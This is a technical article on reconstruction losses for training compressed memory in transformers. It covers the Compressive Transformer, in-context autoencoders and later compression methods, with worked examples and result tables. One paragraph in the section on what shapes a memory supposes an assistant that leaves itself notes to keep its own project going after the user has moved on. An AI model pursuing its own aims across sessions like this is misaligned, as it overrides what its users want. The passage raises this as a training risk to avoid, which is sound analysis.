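# Reconstruction losses for compressed memory in transformers

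## How a transformer's context is compressed and trained

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its context is the text it works from when it produces output, such as a prompt, a document, or the earlier turns of a conversation. Context compression replaces that text, or the numbers the network computed from it, with a much smaller set of vectors called the compressed memory, which the network then reads instead. These vectors become useful only through training, and developers have to choose the training objective. One option is a reconstruction loss, which penalizes failure to recover the context from the compressed memory. The idea comes from the autoencoder, an older kind of network that compresses its input into a smaller representation and then reconstructs the input from it.

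### Tokens, attention and the cost of a long context

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden activation. It represents a single token at the bottom of the stack, and further up it also carries information about the surrounding tokens.

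Attention is the step that moves information between positions. As the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains, each layer multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a layer updating "it" may put most of the weight on "chicken" and "road". In a model that generates text from left to right, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows. Inference software therefore stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of computing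 them again.

A long context requires a lot of computation and storage. Attention compares every position with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the length. *Efficient Transformers* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) surveys the many designs that address this problem. The cache grows only in proportion to the length, but the model reads all of it for each new token (*AnchorKV*, 2026). In *MosaicKV*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, needs 128 gigabytes of cache for eight simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens each, eight times the size of the model. Each token therefore takes about 128 kilobytes of cache, while its text takes about five bytes on disk. At a million tokens per request, the cache reaches a terabyte, and attention accounts for 97.9% of the time between one output token and the next.

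Long inputs also reduce quality. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, notes that they hide relevant evidence among repeated and outdated material, and that models do not use all positions equally well.

### Compressor, memory slots and decoder

The running example comes from *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023). A passage of 2,572 characters becomes 512 tokens. A compressor, the network that turns context into compressed memory, converts those tokens into 128 vectors, called memory slots. A decoder, the network that reads compressed memory, then takes in the 128 slots in place of the 512 tokens, followed by the user's prompt. The compression ratio is the number of context tokens divided by the number of slots, here 512/128 = 4.

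In this design the compressor is the language model itself plus a small set of extra weights, about 1% of the total. It appends 128 special tokens to the passage, and the last layer's output vectors at those positions are the slots. The decoder is the same language model without the extra weights. Some other designs pass on the keys and values from every layer instead of one final vector per slot. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, the Compressive Transformer, that compresses old hidden activations rather than text, so "context" has to cover both.

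A ratio of 4 measures the reduction in positions, not in information. A slot in a model of this size holds about 4,000 numbers, so a single slot takes up more bytes than the whole passage as plain text. The limit on compression is how much information the compressor can encode in those numbers in a form the decoder can use. The decoder has a quarter as many positions to attend to and cache, which reduces the cache from 64 megabytes to 16 at the rate for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The compressor still has to read all 512 tokens once, so compression is mainly useful when the decoder reads the memory many times or writes a long output from it.

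### Losses, gradients and stop-gradients

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network did on a piece of training data. The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through each calculation that led to it. A loss can therefore change a parameter only if an unbroken chain of differentiable steps, called a gradient path, connects the parameter to the loss.

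A stop-gradient deliberately breaks that chain by passing a value forward unchanged and blocking the gradient on the way back. For example, suppose a toy compressor with one parameter u turns a context c into a memory m = u·c, and a toy decoder with one parameter w outputs w·m. If the loss is (w·m − t)², where t is the correct output, the gradient for u is 2(w·m − t)·w·c. With a stop-gradient on m, the loss has the same value and w still receives its gradient, 2(w·m − t)·m, but the gradient for u is zero. This loss therefore still trains the decoder to read the memory, but it no longer trains the compressor.

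### How researchers score recovery

With text, the loss is nearly always cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In a newer draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn against comparing perplexities across models that split text into tokens differently. Bits per character avoids this problem by using base-2 logarithms and dividing the total by the number of characters. Lower is better for all three measures.

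BLEU and exact match look at the text that the decoder produces. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words in the output also occur in the reference text, with a penalty for output that is too short; it goes from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some papers. Exact match, as Ge and colleagues define it for recovered text, is the length of the correct opening stretch divided by the total length. If the first 256 of 512 tokens are right and the 257th is wrong, the score is 0.5, whatever follows. (In question answering the same name usually means the share of answers that agree with the reference answer word for word.)

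Exact match and BLEU can differ widely. If a decoder drops the tenth of 512 tokens and restores the rest perfectly, exact match is 9/512, about 0.02, while BLEU is close to 1. Exact match is too harsh in this case, but BLEU is too lenient when a single wrong word changes a fact. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of compressors of different sizes, gives the example of a white strawberry that is reconstructed as a red one.

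A decoder with a low loss can also recover text poorly because it sees different inputs in training and in use. Training uses teacher forcing, in which the decoder sees the correct tokens 1 to 199 when it predicts token 200, even if it would have got several of them wrong. In use, the decoder has to build on its own earlier output, which is called free decoding, and one error can lead to others throughout the rest of the passage. Suppose the average loss is 0.05 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for the correct token. Over 512 tokens, the probability of the whole passage is e to the power −25.6, or about one in 130 billion. A decoder that drew its tokens at random from its own predictions would almost never restore the passage in full. One that always takes the most likely token does far better, but the loss alone doesn't determine how much better.

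Teacher forcing also means that the compressed memory has to supply only what the decoder cannot work out from the tokens just before. After "the United States of", for example, the decoder can produce "America" without the memory. Training therefore does little to make the compressor store such predictable information.

### Three training signals

Write C for the context and M for the compressed memory. C′ is the text that follows the context, Q is a prompt and A is the answer to it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*, set out the losses in common use, each of them a cross-entropy summed over tokens:

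- Reconstruction loss: −log P(C | M)
- Continuation loss: −log P(C′ | M)
- Task loss: −log P(A | M, Q)

The formulas score different tokens. In the running example, the reconstruction loss scores tokens 1 to 512, the passage itself. It is the sum over t of −log P(c_t | c_1 … c_{t−1}, M), which weighs every token equally, regardless of importance. Any text can serve as training data, since the passage is also the target. When the context consists of activations, as in the Compressive Transformer, the loss uses a distance between the original and restored activations instead of the log-probability.

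The continuation loss covers only the tokens after the first 512, so forgetting a detail does not increase the loss if the detail has no bearing on what comes next. Training with this loss also requires only raw text. The compressor produces the memory without access to the following text, so over many passages it learns to keep the kinds of information that tend to help with prediction.

The task loss is computed only on the tokens of the answer. Someone has to assemble the examples it needs, and Ge and colleagues built a training set of 240,000, each with a context, a prompt and a response. Only the decoder receives the prompt, so the compressor has to keep the information that prompts of that kind usually require.

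If an invoice number appears only in the second line of a passage, a reconstruction loss penalizes every digit that the decoder gets wrong. A continuation loss penalizes errors in the number only if the later text repeats it or depends on it, and a task loss does so only if a training prompt requires it.

Researchers mix these signals. Ge and colleagues train their in-context autoencoder first on reconstruction and continuation together, then on tasks. Liu and colleagues leave out reconstruction, arguing that it can shift the memory away from the information tasks need.

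### What a memory keeps, and what can shape it

A reconstruction loss penalizes every error in reproducing the passage, so its formula is a poor guide to what a trained memory holds. When 128 slots cannot store the whole passage, some information is lost, and the decoder may fill the gap with a plausible guess. One question about these losses is therefore which information they train the memory to keep.

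The other question is whether anything that happens later can shape a memory trained with a reconstruction loss. A session is one bounded stretch of use or training, and a memory write is the act of producing and storing compressed memory. One session writes the memory and a later one reads it. The loss −log P(C | M) does not include the later session and can be computed once the context C and the memory M exist. The later session may still have an influence, either through other losses that train the same compressor or in a way that involves no gradient.

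The way memory is trained matters because memory carries a system's present output into its future input. Gou describes this loop in ordinary deployed systems, which store answers, plans and reflections and return them to the context of later requests. If training scored each memory write by how well later sessions turned out, it would favour any write that raised those scores, whether by recording the facts accurately or by steering what the system did next. An assistant might, for example, learn to leave itself notes that keep its own project going after the user has moved on. Such training could teach a system to pursue aims across sessions, even if nobody intended it to have any aim longer than a single conversation. This is an inference from how gradient training works, not an experimental finding. If it is right, scoring memory only on whether it matches the present context removes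 one direct incentive to write for the sake of later results, provided that those results don't influence training in some other way.

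## The Compressive Transformer and its two local losses

The Compressive Transformer extends Transformer-XL, also from 2019, which reads long text in successive windows. Transformer-XL keeps each layer's activations from recent windows so that later positions can attend to them, and discards them once they reach a certain age. Rae and colleagues at DeepMind compressed the old activations instead. To train the compressor, they tried two reconstruction losses and the model's ordinary prediction loss, so their paper compares the three within a single design.

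### From old activations to memory slots

The model reads n_s tokens at a time. Every layer has an ordinary memory, which holds its n_m most recent past activations in full, and a compressed memory of n_cm slots. Both are first-in-first-out queues. For each new window, a layer goes through four steps:

1. It updates the positions in the window by attention over the compressed memory, the ordinary memory and the window itself.
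2. It evicts the n_s oldest activations from the ordinary memory.
3. Its compressor, f_c, turns those n_s vectors into n_s/c memory slots, where c is the compression ratio.
4. The window's own activations enter the ordinary memory, and the new slots enter the compressed memory. If the compressed memory is full, its oldest slots drop out for good.

The main experiments used Enwik8, a benchmark of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia that models predict one character at a time. Rae and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a window of 768, an ordinary memory of 768, a compressed memory of 1,152 and a compression ratio of 3. At each step, each layer compressed the 768 activations of the previous window into 256 slots. Each layer stored 1,920 vectors, which covered 768 + 3 × 1,152 = 4,224 past positions. The TransformerXL they trained for comparison stored 2,304 vectors per layer, one for each past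 position.

Information can travel further than this, because an activation already contains what lower layers attended to. The maximum range is the number of layers times (n_m + c·n_cm), or about 100,000 characters for this model. This figure does not measure how much information is retained over that distance.

The paper tests several compressors. Mean pooling averages each group of c neighbouring activations, and max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension. The "most-used" method keeps the activations that received the most attention and drops the others. These three methods have no trainable parameters. A one-dimensional convolution with a ratio of 3 computes each slot as W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + W₃a₃ + b, where a₁ to a₃ are neighbouring activations and the matrices W and the vector b are learned. Mean pooling is the special case in which each matrix multiplies by one third and b is zero.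 A dilated convolution works the same way on activations further apart.

### Why the compressor got a loss of its own

The main network learns by predicting the next token. The model first reads a compressed slot in the window after the compressor writes it, so the prediction loss can train the compressor only through backpropagation through time, which sends gradients back through a sequence of memory updates. Training has to store the computation for every window until the gradient has passed through it. If a slot becomes useful only five windows after it is written, the gradient has to pass back through all five. Rae and colleagues said they tried local losses because of these computational demands. Local losses need only quantities that the layer already has when it writes the slot.

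Their first local loss is an auto-encoding loss:

L = ‖old_mem − g(new_cm)‖₂

Here old_mem is the block of evicted activations, new_cm is the slots that the compressor makes from it, and g is a learned decoder that expands the slots back to the original number of vectors. The double bars stand for the Euclidean length of the difference. g is used only to compute the loss. When the model predicts text, it attends to the slots directly.

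Rae and colleagues call this a lossless objective because it reaches zero only when g restores every number. The name describes the target; in practice, three vectors compressed into one of the same width can rarely be recovered exactly. The loss depends only on the size of the remaining error, so an error in a direction that no part of the attention layer uses adds as much to the loss as an equal error in a direction that every later prediction depends on.

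### The attention-reconstruction loss, line by line

The second loss compares what the layer would read from the old activations with what it would read from the slots. The algorithm that Rae and colleagues give for it has eight lines:

1. Set the total loss to zero.
2. Repeat the remaining lines for each layer.
3. Take h, the activations of the current window, and apply a stop-gradient.
4. Take old_mem, the evicted activations, and apply a stop-gradient.
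5. Take the layer's query, key and value matrices, Q, K and V, and apply a stop-gradient.
6. Define attn(h, m) as softmax((hQ)(mK)ᵀ)(mV), which is attention from the current window to any set of vectors m. It leaves out the relative position terms that the model uses in its real attention.
7. Compute new_cm = f_c(old_mem).
8. Add ‖attn(h, old_mem) − attn(h, new_cm)‖₂ to the total.

Because of the three stop-gradients, this loss can change only the parameters of f_c. It uses the layer's existing attention matrices to read from memory, so there is no separate decoder to train. The queries, hQ, come from the current window, which is later than the activations in old_mem. In the Enwik8 set-up it is the very next window, so the text that follows the old activations has some influence on what the compressor learns to keep.

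A small example shows how the two losses differ. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers, and the layer uses the first as the key, the second as the value, and ignores the third. The compressor must compress the activations (1, 4, 9) and (1, 2, −9) into one slot. Their keys are equal, so attention weights them equally for any query and returns the value 3. The slot (1, 3, 0) also returns 3, so the attention-reconstruction loss is zero. But if g restores both activations from that slot as (1, 3, 0), the auto-encoding loss is √164, or about 12.8, nearly all of it from the third number.

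Rae and colleagues call the second objective lossy because the compressor may discard information that the layer no longer attends to. Mean pooling would produce the same slot as in the example, so averaging works well when neighbouring activations have similar keys. If the keys differ, a query that matches only the first activation should read 4, while one that matches only the second should read 2. A single slot cannot return both, and the best compromise depends on which kind of query is more common in the training data.

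### Separate objectives for the network and the compressor

Neither local loss sends gradients into the main network. Rae and colleagues report that letting them through prevents learning, but they don't describe how it fails. A likely explanation is that the network could lower a compression loss by making all its activations zero. Any compressor could then restore them perfectly, but they would be useless for prediction. Letting the attention-reconstruction loss change the value matrix V would allow a similar shortcut, because setting V to zero would make both readouts zero and therefore identical.

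The stop-gradients give the main network and the compressor one objective each. The main network learns to predict text, including how to use the slots the compressor currently produces. The compressor learns to preserve activations, or attention outputs, that the main network has learned to produce for prediction. The prediction and compression losses therefore update separate parameters, so there is no need to choose a weight for combining them.

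### Which training signal worked best

The table gives the results on Enwik8 in bits per character, where lower is better. For each row, Rae and colleagues tried compression ratios of 2, 3 and 4 and reported the best.

| Compressor | Training signal for the compressor | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Prediction loss, through time | 0.996 |
| Max pooling | None | 0.986 |
| Convolution | Auto-encoding loss | 0.984 |
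| Mean pooling | None | 0.982 |
| Most-used | None | 0.980 |
| Dilated convolution | Attention-reconstruction loss | 0.977 |
| Convolution | Attention-reconstruction loss | 0.973 |

The three rows with an ordinary convolution are the easiest to compare because they use the same compressor. Replacing the auto-encoding loss with the attention-reconstruction loss improves the score by 0.011, or about 1%. The difference is small, and each row has a single figure with no measure of variation between runs. But the two rows with the attention-reconstruction loss have better scores than all the others.

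The auto-encoding result is weaker than its middling rank suggests. The convolution trained with this loss did slightly worse than plain averaging. It also did no better than the same paper's TransformerXL baseline, which scored 0.984 without compressed memory, although the memory sizes may have differed. On this evidence, training the slots to restore old activations improved the model's text prediction little or not at all.

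The poor result for the prediction loss is harder to interpret. To pass gradients to the compressor, Rae and colleagues ran the model over twice the usual sequence length and halved the batch, the number of sequences processed together, to fit the longer computation into the hardware's memory. Batch size may matter a good deal. The TransformerXL baseline improved from 0.995 to 0.984 when they updated its parameters less often, which raises the effective batch size, though they attribute the gain partly to the model having come to rely on continual updates. That change is almost as large as the 0.012 between the first and third rows of the table. The doubled sequence also spans only two windows, so the compressor could learn what helps in the next window but nothing about later ones. The experiment shows that a local loss that needs less computation beat a short, small-batch version of backpropagation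 through time, but it doesn't establish that later predictions are a worse guide to what a memory should keep.

### What the gain on rare words measures

The complete model did well for its time. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Rae and colleagues reached a perplexity of 17.1, against 18.1 for their TransformerXL. Rare words gained the most:

| Occurrences in the training text | TransformerXL perplexity | Compressive Transformer perplexity | Reported gain |
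|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 61.2 | 55.9 | 9.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 188 | 158 | 21% |
| Fewer than 100 | 1,123 | 937 | 19.9% |

A gain of 20% means that the model gives the correct word a probability about 20% higher on average. This makes sense if a rare word, such as a surname, is hard to predict except from an earlier appearance in the same article, which a longer memory can still reach. However, the paper compares a model with a compressed memory to one without, and it does not break down the results of the different losses by word frequency. The gain could therefore come from the longer range alone, and mean pooling might have produced much of it.

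The same problem affects an attention result that Rae and colleagues take as evidence that the network learns to preserve salient information. Averaged over 20,000 sequences, the trained Enwik8 model attended more to its compressed memory than to the oldest part of its ordinary memory, although the compressed memory covers older text. But they compared groups with equal numbers of vectors, and each compressed slot stands for several activations, so a group of slots would attract extra attention even if the compressor did not select what to keep.

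"Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling" also tests the model in a reinforcement learning agent that had to remember an object from one room and pick a different one in the next. A compression ratio of 4 worked best, and an agent with a ratio of 1, meaning no compression, did not learn the task as well. This shows that an agent can act on what the slots contain, but again, changing the compression ratio also changes how far back the memory reaches.

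### Reconstruction in recurrent networks

Local losses for memory are older than the Compressive Transformer. Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, used them to train recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep all their memory in a fixed-size state. They picked a random point in the sequence and fed the network's state there to a small decoder. In one version the decoder had to reproduce a stretch of input from before that point, and in the other it had to predict the stretch that followed. They first trained the network on this auxiliary loss alone, then on the sum of the auxiliary loss and the loss for its main task, classifying the sequence.

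One test presented images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, as a sequence of 784 steps. Trinh and colleagues let gradients travel back no more than 300 steps. A network without an auxiliary loss got only 11.3% of the digits right, about the level of guessing, because the last 300 pixels are mostly blank background. Accuracy rose to 96.4% with the reconstruction loss and to 95.4% with the prediction loss. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 49.0% without an auxiliary loss, 65.9% with the reconstruction loss and 64.7% with the prediction loss. Even when gradients could travel through the whole sequence, a network without an auxiliary loss reached 58.8% on those photographs.

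Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that an auxiliary loss can help a network carry information over a distance that the gradient of its main loss never crosses. In their experiments, reconstructing the past worked slightly better than predicting what came next. The reconstruction loss also changed the main network directly, an approach that failed in the Compressive Transformer. The targets probably explain the difference. The Compressive Transformer reconstructs activations that the network produces itself, so training can make them easier to restore. It cannot do that to the pixels and characters that Trinh and colleagues reconstructed, because those come from the data.

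### Later attempts with internal activations

*TransformerFAM* (Hwang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Google, tested a reconstruction loss that did not improve performance. Each layer of the transformer has a working memory of 64 vectors, which it rewrites after every block of 1,024 tokens. The loss compared the layer's original outputs for a block with outputs regenerated from the updated memory and the block's queries. The paper reports this result in an appendix of failed ideas and gives no figures, so the size of any effect is unknown.

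Two features of the design may have left the loss with little to add. TransformerFAM's memory is recurrent, so each version must carry forward what earlier versions held, but the extra loss measures only how well the memory restores the latest block. Reducing that loss could crowd out older information. Hwang and colleagues also copied a random stretch of 256 tokens to the end of each example in their standard training data and trained the model to repeat it. If the failed run used the same data, training already rewarded the model for keeping the text recoverable.

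Other researchers have made reconstruction work by combining it with a second objective. *EchoKV* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the key-value cache of a trained language model without changing the model's parameters. It keeps every position but drops some of the numbers stored for each one. A linear network predicts the missing numbers from those that remain and from the complete cache of a nearby layer. The network is trained first to minimize the squared error in the restored keys and values, much like the Compressive Transformer's auto-encoding loss, and then to minimize the squared error in the attention output, much like its attention-reconstruction loss.

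Ji and colleagues report that the first stage alone gives worse results on long contexts, which they attribute to the lack of any direct pressure to preserve the attention output. This agrees with the Enwik8 result, though the model and the method of saving space are different. They still keep the first stage because it gives the second a good starting point. With half the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.5 on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, compared with 49.9 with the full cache.

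Later work has not always kept the compressor separate from the main network either. *Bottlenecked Semantic Compression by Representation Reconstruction* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the internal vectors that a vision model computes for patches of an image. It adds its reconstruction loss to the task loss with a weight of 0.05, a tuning constant of the kind the Compressive Transformer avoided. The loss is contrastive, meaning it is low only if a restored vector resembles its own original and differs from other restored vectors. It therefore penalizes a network that makes all its vectors identical, which is one of the shortcuts that a plain distance loss allows.

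Newer methods also match the memory's total attention weight relative to the current window, which the 2019 loss leaves out. When a transformer attends to its memory and the current window together, the attention weights across all positions must sum to one. In the earlier example, two old activations with the same key are counted separately in this normalization, but the slot that replaces them is counted only once. The compressed memory would then have half the original's weight relative to the current window, even though it returns the right value when read alone. The attention-reconstruction loss does not penalize this, because it computes attention over the old activations and over the slots separately.

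*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) therefore fits a shorter cache to reproduce both the attention output and the total pull, which it calls attention mass, over a set of reference queries. It corrects the mass by adding a learned bias to each slot's attention score. In the example, a bias of ln 2, about 0.69, would double the slot's pull and restore the balance. *ARC-KV* (2026) has the same two targets but trains a selection network once for each language model, to avoid repeating a slow search for every new context. The Compressive Transformer had less need of such a correction because its main network trained with the slots in place and could adjust its queries and keys to them, which a model can't do if its cache is compressed only after training.

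## In-context autoencoders and the recovery of text from memory slots

The in-context autoencoder (ICAE), which Ge and colleagues developed at Microsoft in 2023, restores text from memory slots, whereas the Compressive Transformer restores activations. ICAE adds compression to a pretrained language model without changing that model, while the Compressive Transformer's main network trains with the slots from the start. Several later systems use ICAE's approach but change what a slot contains or how they recover the text from it.

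### Memory tokens, LoRA and a frozen decoder

With the 512-token passage from the first section, one step of reconstruction training goes as follows:

1. The compressor turns the passage into 128 slots at the positions of the special tokens appended to it, called memory tokens. Each memory token has a learned input vector and gathers information through attention from the whole passage and from the memory tokens before it.
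2. The decoder receives the slots in the places where word vectors normally go. After them comes a special token called AE, for autoencoding, which signals that the original text should follow.
3. Under teacher forcing, the decoder assigns a probability to each of the 512 original tokens, and these probabilities give the reconstruction loss.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the decoder to the slots, and from there into the compressor.

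The compressor is the language model with a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model by training relatively few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx. Ge and colleagues used Llama-7b for their main reconstruction tests. In that model, W is 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. They set the rank to 128, so B is 4,096 × 128 and A is 128 × 4,096, about one million numbers together. They corrected the query and value matrices in each of the 32 layers, for a total of 67 million numbers, about 1% of the model.

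Training changes only these corrections and the input vectors of the special tokens. All other weights in the compressor and decoder stay fixed. The gradient still passes through the frozen decoder to the slots, which a stop-gradient would prevent. The compressor therefore has to learn to produce vectors that an ordinary language model can already use, and the decoder can still handle ordinary prompts.

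### From reconstruction to instructions

In the first stage of training, Ge and colleagues combined the reconstruction loss with a continuation loss, because they expected reconstruction alone to be too simple a task to generalize well. The total loss was λ times the reconstruction loss plus (1 − λ) times the continuation loss, and values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection. This stage ran for 200,000 updates of 256 examples each, or about 51 million examples.

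The second stage, instruction tuning, used a task loss. Ge and colleagues took 20,000 texts from the Pile and had GPT-4 write 15 prompts with answers for each, ten about specific points in the text and five general ones. Because the decoder is frozen, this stage can change only what the compressor writes to the slots.

GPT-4 then compared answers based on slots with answers that the same model gave from the full text. For Llama-2-7b-chat with 128 slots, the slot-based answer was worse in 45.4% of cases, better in 19.6% and about as good in the rest. With 256 slots, a compression ratio of only 2, it was worse in 22.2% and better in 22.0%. A later section covers how much the first stage contributes to such answers.

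### How much text 128 slots can restore

Ge and colleagues tested recovery before instruction tuning. With Llama-7b and 128 slots, BLEU and exact match were both close to 100% for passages of up to 300 tokens. Both began to fall beyond 400 tokens. At 500 tokens, median BLEU was still above 0.98 but median exact match was close to 0.6, so the first error in a typical passage came after about 300 tokens.

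Reconstruction was much worse with fewer slots. At 500 tokens, 128 slots gave a BLEU score above 95%, but 64 or 32 slots scored well below that. Ge and colleagues concluded that compressing text more than fourfold is difficult. A stronger language model helps somewhat. At 512 tokens, the loss was 0.017 per token with Llama-7b and 0.004 with Llama-2-13b. The larger model can predict more of the text without the slots, and its slots are also wider, at 5,120 numbers each.

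Ge and colleagues print one restored passage in full, the abstract of a study of in-context learning (ICL), a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The first error drops a single word, changing "Large pretrained language models" to "Large pretrained models". This hardly matters to a reader, but it reduces exact match for the whole abstract to almost zero. A later, more serious error changes "ICL behaves similarly to explicit finetuning at the prediction level" to "ICL behaves like us to the same extent". This turns the study's main finding into nonsense, although the sentences around it are nearly intact. Ge and colleagues compare such errors to the slips people make when they memorize a text, a comparison that fits the missing word better than the later error.

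They also measured how well the decoder predicts the text that follows the context. The table gives perplexities for Llama-7b.

| Context length in tokens | With the full context | With 128 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9.99 | 10.15 |
| 256 | 9.45 | 9.77 |
| 512 | 9.01 | 9.50 |

Even in the first row, where there is one slot for every token, the slots do slightly worse than the text, so some of the loss comes from converting text into slots rather than from having too few slots. In the last row, 128 slots that replace 512 tokens give a perplexity of 9.50, about the same as 256 tokens of ordinary text in the row above, so by this measure each slot is worth about two tokens.

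In a test on longer contexts, memory slots again performed about as well as twice as many ordinary tokens. Ge and colleagues compressed a long text in separate chunks and placed the slots end to end. This failed at first because the decoder had never received more than one group of slots, but training on a small number of examples with several groups fixed this. After that, 2,048 slots made from 8,192 tokens performed about as well as 4,096 ordinary tokens.

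*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) questions the recovery scores because Llama's training data may overlap with the Pile. If it does, the decoder could produce parts of a test passage from its own weights rather than from the slots. Scores are far worse for random text, but that doesn't settle whether the decoder is using memorized text, because random text is also harder to predict for a model that has memorized nothing.

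### Keys and values in place of output vectors

An ICAE slot is a single vector that enters the decoder at the first layer. Each layer then computes a key and a value from the slot's current representation. In 500xCompressor, Li and colleagues instead take the keys and values that the compressor computed for its memory tokens in every layer and put them directly into the decoder's cache.

Both kinds of slot take up the same space in the decoder's cache, but they can carry very different amounts of information. In Llama-3-8B, the model used in these experiments, the keys and values for one position total 65,536 numbers. For an ICAE slot, all of these derive from a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

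The rest of the design is close to ICAE's. The compressor is a LoRA-adapted copy of the language model, and the decoder is frozen. Training begins with text reconstruction and then moves to question answering. Li and colleagues trigger reconstruction with the ordinary beginning-of-text token instead of a new AE token.

To rule out the decoder recalling text from its weights, they trained on abstracts of scientific papers published before July 2023 and tested on abstracts published after January 2024, well past the knowledge cut-off they give for the language model. They compressed passages of 96 to 480 tokens into 16, 4 or 1 slots, so the compression ratio ranged from 6 to 480. At every setting, the restored text scored 12 to 27 BLEU points higher than text restored by an ICAE trained on the same data.

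Better recovery did not always produce better answers. The next table gives the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, over five question-answering datasets. The same model scored 61.4 when given the full text and suitable instructions.

| Slots | 500xCompressor | ICAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45.3 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 39.0 | 25.7 |

The two systems perform almost equally well except with one slot, where the extra numbers in each slot seem to matter most. The table probably understates how much using fewer slots hurts performance, because Li and colleagues trained the one-slot models on reconstruction for 103,800 steps and the 16-slot models for 42,000.

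In one of the paper's examples, the decoder reconstructs a 96-token mathematical abstract from 4 memory slots. It changes "Kato complexes of logarithmic de Rham-Witt sheaves" to "Kato modules of logarithmic de Rham-Witt complexes". These words all occur in the abstract, but the decoder has attached them to the wrong objects.

### Recovery without the preceding words

In ICAE and 500xCompressor, the decoder has the preceding words to help it restore the next one. Wang and Xiao (2024), in *LoMA*, take that help away. The name stands for Lossless Compressed Memory Attention. During training they divide text into chunks and give each chunk three zones. At a compression ratio of 4 with 8 slots, the zones are:

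- a reading zone with 32 tokens of ordinary text;
- a memory zone with 8 copies of a memory token, which attend to the reading zone and to each other;
- a repetition zone with 32 copies of a repetition token, each of which attends only to the memory zone and to itself.

The twentieth repetition token has to output the twentieth token of the reading zone without access to the nineteenth. The memory therefore has to supply even a word like "America" after "the United States of", which ICAE's decoder could guess from the preceding words. The model stores the keys and values of the memory tokens in every layer. At inference there is no repetition zone, and the model deletes the reading zone's keys and values as soon as it has processed the memory tokens.

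Wang and Xiao train this memory with both the repetition loss and the ordinary next-token loss on every reading zone. Text in later chunks attends to the memory zones of all earlier chunks, so a slot also receives gradients from the prediction of later text in the same training example. Their derivation of the gradients treats a single chunk and leaves out these gradients from later text.

Wang and Xiao fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text and tested repetition on school mathematics problems. At a compression ratio of 4 with 8 slots, they report that the model repeated 99.84% of tokens correctly and 71.56% of zones without any error. These figures are inconsistent, because an error rate of 0.16% over the 32 tokens in a zone averages 0.05 errors per zone, so at least 94.9% of zones should be free of errors. If the lower figure is right, more than a quarter of the zones contained errors, and the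 memory was not lossless. At a ratio of 8 with 8 slots, only 35.3% of zones were free of errors.

### Selected activations as slots

*DODO* (Qin, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) keeps some of the context's own tokens as memory slots, instead of adding new ones, and drops the rest. A small network scores each token from its activation at the third layer. The highest-scoring tokens become slots, and Dodo stores their activations from every layer. At a compression ratio of 20, a 500-token passage leaves 25 slots. Each slot can represent a stretch of text because a token's activations already carry information about the words before it.

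Selecting the tokens with the highest scores is not differentiable, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. To train the scoring network, Qin and colleagues add a term to the attention from later tokens to a slot. The term is the slot's score s minus a copy of s behind a stop-gradient. Its value is always zero, so it does not change the output, but its gradient with respect to s is one. Training therefore raises a token's score when more attention to that token would reduce the loss. The trained network mostly picks punctuation marks and conjunctions. In a sample of 128 documents, ten kinds of token made up 95% of its choices.

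Qin and colleagues also gave the decoder its own LoRA adapter, so unlike ICAE's decoder, it can adapt to the slots. They trained this version on the Pile with the same Llama-7b model as Ge and colleagues, and the restored text reached a BLEU score of 98% at a ratio of 20. For comparison, they used the ICAE scores from the original paper instead of running it again. For question answering, they trained Dodo to continue a text instead of restoring it, so those results are evidence about a continuation loss, not about reconstruction. Dodo answered 59.1% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test, at a ratio of 5, compared with 64.5% for the full text and 1.4% for no text.

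A ratio of 20 looks far better than ICAE's 4, but the ratio counts positions only. The sizes of the language models show how many numbers each kind of slot holds:

| System | Stored for each slot | Numbers per slot |
|---|---|---|
| ICAE on Llama-7b | One output vector from the last layer | 4,096 |
| 500xCompressor on Llama-3-8B | Keys and values from every layer | 65,536 |
| Dodo on Llama-7b | Activations from every layer | 131,072 |
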